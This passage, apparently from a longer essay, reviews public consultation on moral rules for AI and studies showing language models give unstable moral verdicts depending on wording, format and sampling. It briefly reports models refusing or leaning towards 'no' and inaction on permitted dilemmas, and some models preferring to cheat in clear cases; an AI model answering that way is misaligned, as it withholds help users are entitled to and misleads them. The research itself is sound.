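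Random wavering is different because it doesn't push everyone the same way. Suppose that 55 percent of a population would, on reflection, give a kidney to patient A rather than patient B, and that each person has a 7.6 percent chance of answering against their standing view. On average, 54.2 percent of the answers would favor A. A poll of 101 people would show a majority for B about one time in five, but a poll of 10,001 almost never would.

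Now suppose the wording also leads 6 people in every 100 to switch from A to B. Support for A falls to 48.2 percent. A poll of 101 would still put A ahead more than a third of the time, by luck, while a poll of 10,001 would almost always put B ahead. The larger poll is better at measuring what people say in response to that wording, and for that very reason it is more likely to mislead. (This is only a model. Boerstler and colleagues, who found the unstable answers about kidneys, did not test whether pooled answers are stable.)

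We also don't know whether people are right more than half of the time in gray-area cases. If everyone is equally reliable, a 53 to 47 split over a pair of patients means that each person has either a 53 percent or a 47 percent chance of being right. The majority would be right in the first case and wrong in the second, but we can't tell from the split which case we're in. To use Condorcet's jury theorem, we need an independent reason to trust people's moral judgment on the question. If the question has no right answer, the theorem doesn't apply.

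### Talking before voting

A survey records people's first reactions to a case, while deliberation gives them time to hear evidence and arguments before they answer. Feffer and colleagues cite Hélène Landemore, Scott Page and others who argue that discussion combined with voting can produce better results than voting alone.

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen at random but balanced to resemble the population, who study a question over several meetings. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 citizens and a judge as chair. On abortion, it heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners and women who had faced the decision, and 64 percent of those voting recommended allowing it whatever the woman's reasons. In the 2018 referendum that followed, about 66 percent of voters supported repealing the constitutional ban. In France, an assembly of 184 people discussed the end of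 life in 2022 and 2023, and about three quarters of those voting supported some form of assisted dying.

These assemblies made decisions possible on questions that politicians had avoided. But a third of the Irish members and about a quarter of the French ones were not persuaded, so months of discussion did not make a divisive case clear. The Irish assembly's vote closely matched the referendum result, which shows that the assembly represented the public well, but not that it was right.

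Assemblies are slow and expensive, and some researchers have tried to use AI to run similar discussions with more people. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a language model that acts as a mediator. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a public policy question, and the model drafts statements the group might endorse. The members rank the drafts and criticize the winner, which the model then revises. Across experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants tended to prefer the model's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The best statements gave dissenting views some weight while following the majority.

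Condorcet's argument assumes that people judge independently, but people who move closer together by discussing a case no longer do. If the group accepts a bad argument, everyone makes the same mistake. Deliberation therefore improves a group's judgment only if what people learn outweighs the loss of independence. That is plausible when they begin with false beliefs, for example about how ventilators work. It is less clear with Footbridge, since everyone already knows all the facts of the story.

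AI companies have also asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit group, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. The model showed less social bias in tests than one trained on the company's own principles, and otherwise performed about as well. In 2025 OpenAI compared the views of more than 1,000 people around the world with its own rules for its models. It reported broad agreement and changed some of the rules that people disagreed with.

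Both exercises show that a company can turn public views into changes in a product. They are less helpful with hard cases. Anthropic left out proposals that divided participants into opposing camps, such as one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. This is a sensible way to find rules that most people can accept, but it sets aside the disputes that a designer most needs to settle.

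### Finding the right answer and having the right to choose

People consult the public for two reasons, which are easily confused. The first is that the public may know the right answer, or at least come closer to it than a few engineers would. The second is that the people who must live with a rule are entitled to a say in it, whether or not they choose well. We accept the result of a fair election for the second reason, so those who voted for the loser need not conclude that they were mistaken.

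The evidence gives little support to the first reason in hard cases. Large surveys get different answers about age when the options change, they can magnify a shared bias, and a close vote doesn't show whether people are more reliable than a coin toss. Surveys are more reliable in clear cases, where different methods agree. In both Bigman and Gray's survey and the Moral Machine, for instance, people wanted cars to save more lives rather than fewer, but designers probably didn't need a survey to learn that.

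The second reason for consultation is stronger because it doesn't require a right answer or reliable voters. Consultation, like legislation, gives the people affected a say that a company's private decision would not. But an unstable majority is a weaker mandate than a settled one, so it makes sense to ask people more than once and to review the rule later. Awad and colleagues expect that opinions may change once cars start making these decisions and real people die.

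The Moral Machine was not a vote by this standard. Its visitors were taking part in research on what people think, and nobody had told them they were making rules for other people. Pedestrians without internet access had no say. The researchers never claimed it was a vote, and they wrote in the manuscript of their article that they hoped it would encourage governments to hold inclusive public consultations.

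Even a properly organized vote has to stay within moral limits that don't depend on its result, because we already believe that some rules would be wrong however many people voted for them. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white victims. The answers might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that cars should be programmed to follow it.

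Within those limits, it matters what the public is asked. Designers choose general rules, so questions about rules come closer to the real decision than questions about one baby and one pensioner. But people may endorse a rule such as equal treatment without noticing what it would do in particular cases. An assembly could show its members both the rules and the cases, and let them look for a reflective equilibrium between the two. For example, it could ask how much extra risk to drivers is acceptable to protect cyclists, and list the expected deaths in each group for every option.

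## How do language models answer gray-area cases?

Developers have usually not decided in advance what a chatbot should say about a particular moral dilemma. Researchers have therefore tested language models much as psychologists test people, by giving them dilemmas repeatedly and varying the wording.

In 2023 Scherrer and colleagues gave their clear and ambiguous scenarios to 28 models. They asked each question in six forms, combining three styles of wording with both orders of the options, and collected several answers to each form because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely piece.

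Most of the models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and had no firm preference in the ambiguous ones. Some of the smallest models had no firm preference even in clear scenarios, partly because their choice depended on which option came first. GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2 usually had firm preferences even in ambiguous scenarios, and those preferences largely agreed. All four favored refusing to help a dying mother end her life. They also favored continuing a revolution that would free many people but get others imprisoned or killed. The researchers suspected that training on human preferences had produced this agreement, but they could not test that.

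### Everyday quarrels, told in different ways

Recent studies have varied one thing at a time to see what changes the models' answers. The largest, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict.

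Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote every post in eleven ways meant to keep the quarrel the same. Some rewrites made a trivial edit, such as adding a remark about the weather. Others retold the story from a different viewpoint, for example by replacing "I" with "the main person", or added a persuasive line such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted." The four models gave 129,156 judgments on the new versions. Separately, the researchers changed only the format of the request for some posts.

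| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (share of posts with differing verdicts in three tries) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail | 7.5% |
| A persuasive line | 10.8% |
| The narrative viewpoint | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions at all | 55.0% |

Trivial edits changed the models' verdicts no more than asking again did. Changing the viewpoint had a much larger effect, although two reviewers who checked 100 of the rewritten posts agreed that all of them kept the central conflict. Not every changed verdict should count as a mistake, because readers learn something about people from how they tell their own story. In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. When the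 post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking whether he was at fault, three blamed him. A human reader might also find him less sympathetic.

The effect of the format is harder to excuse, because the format adds nothing to the story. Moving the same instructions to a system message, where developers put standing instructions, changed 39 percent of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11 percent of Claude's. In a larger comparison that included the rewritten posts, verdicts from different structured formats matched only 67.6 percent of the time.

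When the models had to start with a verdict, they blamed the narrator in 38 percent of cases. With no instructions, they blamed the narrator in 9 percent and gave no verdict in 21 percent. They mostly offered sympathy and practical advice. The 55 percent in the table is probably too high, because another model had to sort these free replies into the five categories. Two people who sorted a sample by hand agreed on only 66 percent of it.

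Four models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts in the same kind of test.

### "He should" and "he should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested whether models judge an action consistently when a statement proposes it and when a statement forbids it. They used 14 dilemmas, including one about a repairman who could rob a store to pay for surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability. A model had to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". Elkins and Chun counted both agreement with the first statement and disagreement with the second as support for the robbery.

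The researchers tested 16 models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek V3.2. Across all the dilemmas, the eight American commercial models supported the act 25 percent of the time when the statement contained "should" and 34 percent when it contained "should not". With the same change in wording, support fell from 37 to 21 percent for four models from Chinese companies and rose from 24 to 77 percent for four small open models, which anyone can download and run.

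The apparent wholesale reversal in the last result can be explained by the small models' tendency to disagree with whatever they were shown. They disagreed with 76 percent of the "should" statements and 77 percent of the "should not" statements, so the result is very little evidence of how they judge robbery.

A person can also sensibly reject both statements. Someone who thinks the bystander in Switch may turn the trolley but doesn't have to would deny both that he should and that he should not. Elkins and Chun had people read 198 replies to check for this, and only one reply expressed that position. The readers also found that 39 of the 102 replies counted as support did not support the act, and 25 of those 39 opposed it. In 13 percent of all the replies, the reasoning contradicted the verdict. So the instability is real, but simple counts of "agree" and "disagree" exaggerate it.

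Elkins and Chun compared models by the gap between each model's highest and lowest rate of support across four wordings. Two of the wordings also mentioned the goal, such as saving the daughter, so the wordings differed by more than a "not". The gap was 0.18 for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, 0.37 for GPT-5.2, 0.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Grok 4.1 had a gap of 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it, so reasoning seems to help with this problem more than it did with the Reddit posts. With only 14 dilemmas, the margins of error are wide and the exact ranking is unreliable.

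Larger models can also lean towards "no". *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. When the greater good conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually recommended doing nothing, and they did so more often than people did. In a second study with 490 people, according to the preprint, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. Such a model could advise someone against keeping a promise if asked whether to keep it, and against breaking the same promise if asked whether to break it. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases also appeared in more naturalistic dilemmas, where the human participants did not show them.

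Single words and even labels can have large effects too. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, asked GPT-4o and a group of people to rate, from 0 to 5, how far sentences expressed an obligation. In sentences about ordinary situations that involved no duty, adding a word such as "must" raised people's average rating from 1.9 to 3.3 and GPT-4o's from 0.1 to 4.9. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

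### Switch and Footbridge

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, reported that in trolley cases OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini chose more often than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person to save five. They wondered whether better reasoning was making models more utilitarian. They used one wording for each case, which named the problem, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and demanded a yes or no.

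Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with four models and several wordings. One new wording described the case instead of naming it, and another asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model answered yes to sacrificing the one person.

| Model | Switch, original | Switch, described | Switch, "permissible" | Footbridge, original | Footbridge, described | Footbridge, "permissible" |
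|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

GPT-4o refused to answer the original trolley question, or gave no clear answer, 69 percent of the time, which is the only reason it seemed reluctant to turn the trolley. When the question spelled out the case, GPT-4o always answered yes. On Footbridge, the two reasoning models endorsed pushing the man more often than GPT-4o did, but their answers depended heavily on the wording.

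Himmelreich treats these questions as equivalent, but they aren't quite, because someone could think that pushing the man is permissible without advising anyone to do it. This difference doesn't explain GPT-4o-mini's jump from 7 to 92, because the model also answered yes to every version of Switch, including one in which Himmelreich had swapped the meanings of yes and no. It also can't explain GPT-4o's answers about Switch, which changed as soon as the case was described.

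The models' agreement about Switch may be the more striking result. When they answered, all four endorsed turning the trolley nearly every time in the two new versions, although philosophers still disagree about whether to turn it.

Himmelreich also found, by accident, that a model's answers can change between sessions. On March 5, 2026, GPT-4o answered yes to the original Switch question 30 percent of the time. Nine days later, the same version of the model answered yes to the same wording 14 percent of the time. Answers were steady within each session. He suspects that OpenAI had changed its safety filters or some other part of the system around the model.

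### Can the answers be put in order?

Researchers can also test a model's judgments for consistency, which doesn't require deciding which answers are right. If a model judges betraying a friend to be worse than defying a parent, and defying a parent worse than insulting a stranger, it should judge betraying the friend worse than insulting the stranger. Philosophers and economists call this property transitivity. If the model instead judges insulting the stranger to be worse, no ranking of wrongs could produce all three judgments.

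In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1. They used existing short descriptions of wrongdoing, which earlier researchers had sorted by the value each act violates, such as physical care, fairness or loyalty. The seven values form 21 pairs, and for each pair the models chose the worse of two acts, one violating each value. The researchers repeated this at six levels of severity and with the acts in both orders, giving 60 complete sets of answers across the five models. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so they did not have to ask each question repeatedly.

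In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers fitted a single ranking. That number fell to 8 when every choice had to have a probability of at least 90 percent, and 6 of those 8 sets came from GPT-5.2. These results are far better than chance, although Wasson and colleagues present them as poor. Only 5,040 of the 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) ways to answer 21 such questions fit a ranking of seven items, so random answers would pass about once in 400 sets.

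The effect of order is more worrying. Swapping which act came first changed the ranking, or the pattern of circular judgments, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok 4.1 ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other.

When the researchers averaged each model's answers over all twelve sets, four of the five models now had a transitive ranking. The four rankings were nearly the same, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Most people in an earlier study had put the same two values at the top and bottom. But the averaged rankings did not match any individual set. A user gets one answer to one wording, so the averages give a misleading impression that the models share a settled and rather human morality. The averaged rankings also may not reflect the models' values, because the examples of physical harm were more severe than the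 examples of disloyalty at every level.

All these models answered without reasoning first, and Wasson and colleagues left out Claude because Anthropic does not release the probabilities they needed. None of the studies covers models released in the second half of 2026, so the exact figures may be out of date. But the same kinds of failure have persisted through several generations, from the small models of 2023 to GPT-5.2.

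### How a model's wavering differs from a person's

A person who answers a dilemma twice may remember the first answer, but a model normally has no memory of earlier conversations. Researchers can therefore ask it the same question fifteen times in a minute and measure how much its answers vary by chance. Some models are very consistent. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times in a row on 96 percent of the Reddit posts.

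They can also remove chance by setting the temperature to zero. When Elkins and Chun did this with seven models, the effect of the wording did not shrink, and seems to have grown. Without chance, a model gives the same answer every time it sees the same wording, but its answers to different wordings can still differ.

People seem to waver mostly over close calls, but the same may not be true of models. A model's answer may reflect good arguments on both sides in its training text, a question format that resembles text where one answer usually follows, or a filter the company has adjusted. These causes can be hard to tell apart from the answer alone. A model can also weigh reasons carefully in its reply without those reasons having determined its verdict, as the replies that contradict themselves suggest.

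The largest difference between a model's advice and a friend's is scale. If a thousand people ask one model whether to report a colleague, its bias pushes them all the same way, whereas the moods and oversights of a thousand friends would push in different directions. If the model answers yes 70 percent of the time, about 700 of them will get a yes and 300 a no, in a weighted lottery that nobody has told them about. At temperature zero, all thousand get the same answer. A company can therefore switch between a lottery and a uniform rule by changing a technical setting, without anyone treating it as a moral choice.

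This matters more if people follow the advice, which Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it in several ways whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for and sometimes against. They kept three answers of each kind, showed one to each of 1,851 Americans, and then asked them to judge Switch or Footbridge.

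People who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to approve of it, and in the Footbridge case the advice reversed the majority's verdict. Knowing that a chatbot had written the advice made almost no difference. Yet 80 percent said they would have made the same judgment without it. The researchers analyzed only the 767 people who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was, so the effect on people who pay less attention could be smaller. The experiment also compared opposite pieces of advice with each other, not with no advice.

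*A moral Turing test* found that people often struggled to tell a model's moral justifications from a person's. They agreed more with justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who actually wrote them, but in the more complex scenarios they tended to prefer the model's. If this preference holds generally, people may rely on models most in the cases where the answers are least stable.

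### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents describing how their models should behave. In the current version of its constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to approach moral questions as humbly as open factual ones and to spread its confidence over several moral views instead of adopting one theory. Claude should also take intuitions seriously as evidence and adjust principles and intuitions to each other, which is close to reflective equilibrium.

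On questions such as abortion, where informed people disagree because their values differ, Anthropic's default is for Claude to explain the main positions fairly and not volunteer its own opinion. This reticence does not apply where the evidence is clear. Anthropic also sets out a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping someone build a weapon capable of mass casualties, however good the argument for an exception may seem. It asks Claude to consider everyone who might plausibly send the same message and to treat its reply as a policy rather than a single choice.

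OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar structure. By default, OpenAI's models should take an objective point of view and describe the significant positions on a disputed question, without giving poorly supported ones equal weight. The spec also includes some rules that neither the businesses that build on the models nor their users can override.

Presenting both sides seems a sensible default for a system with millions of users, because its advice easily sways people. It suits someone thinking about euthanasia in general better than someone who has to decide tonight whether to tell a friend about an affair. It also makes many of the experiments harder to interpret, because a test that allows only "yes" or "no" rules out the two-sided answer that developers ask for. A model's forced choice may therefore tell us little about the advice it would normally give. The free replies to the Reddit posts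 are closer to ordinary use, and the models withheld a verdict in about a fifth of them.

These defaults also require a model to first identify which questions are disputed, so that it can present both sides of those and answer the others plainly.

### Can wavering reveal a gray case?

One proposal is to use the model's own inconsistency to identify gray-area cases. The system would ask the model the same question several times. If the answers agreed, it would treat the case as clear, and if they differed, it would present both sides or refer the case to a person.

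Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested something close to this. They asked each model about 200 posts fifteen times and summarized the spread of verdicts as a number between 0 and 1:

normalized entropy = −(the sum, over the five verdicts, of p × log p) ÷ log 5

Here p is the share of answers that gave each verdict. The result is 0 if all fifteen answers agree and 1 if they are spread evenly over the five verdicts. A split of eight to seven between two verdicts gives about 0.43.

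Posts with a wider spread were more likely to get a different verdict after a rewrite. When the researchers measured the spread and the changes in separate runs, the correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, from 0.37 to 0.71, but the separate-run test is stricter and therefore the better guide. Depending on the model, the predicted chance of a change was 15 to 25 percent at a spread of 0.05 and 35 to 55 percent at 0.4.

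Wavering is therefore a useful but weak warning, since even posts on which a model hardly wavered had a substantial chance of getting a new verdict. These figures also relate one kind of instability in a model to another. They do not show that people disagree about the same posts, which is what would make the posts gray in the ordinary sense. Scherrer and colleagues' survey is more direct evidence, because people had checked which scenarios were clear. Its results support using wavering to detect gray areas for most of the 28 models, but undermine it for GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2, which gave firm answers to many of the ambiguous scenarios. The method is not very promising, because these were the most capable models of their day.

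Asking only a few times can also hide inconsistency. Suppose a model gives one answer 80 percent of the time and the opposite answer 20 percent of the time. The probability that three tries all agree is 0.8³ + 0.2³, or 52 percent, so three tries would miss the inconsistency more than half the time. Fifteen tries would miss it less than 4 percent of the time. Repeating the question at temperature zero would not reveal the inconsistency, regardless of the number of tries.

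Consistent answers may also be wrong. In two of the clear scenarios in the 2023 survey, a basketball player could pretend that an opponent had fouled him, and an amateur runner could take a shortcut in a marathon. At least 7 of the 28 models strongly preferred to cheat in each. A detector based on consistency would have marked those cases as clear and accepted the wrong answers.

A better detector would vary the question as well as repeat it. It could reverse the order of the options, switch between "should" and "should not", retell the story in the third person, and put the same case to models from different companies. Some evidence suggests that comparing models would help. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva looked for places where reasoning models rechecked their conclusions. When one model did this on a post, the others usually did too. Models agreed on the verdict 25 percent of the time on the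 posts with the most rechecking, compared with 82 percent on the posts with the least.

Models from different companies can still share a bias, since they learn from much of the same text, and four of them agreed about the dying mother. Answers that stay the same therefore show only that the models agree, and someone still has to check a sample of those cases against people's judgments. If the answers change, the system has good reason to slow down, present both sides or ask a person.
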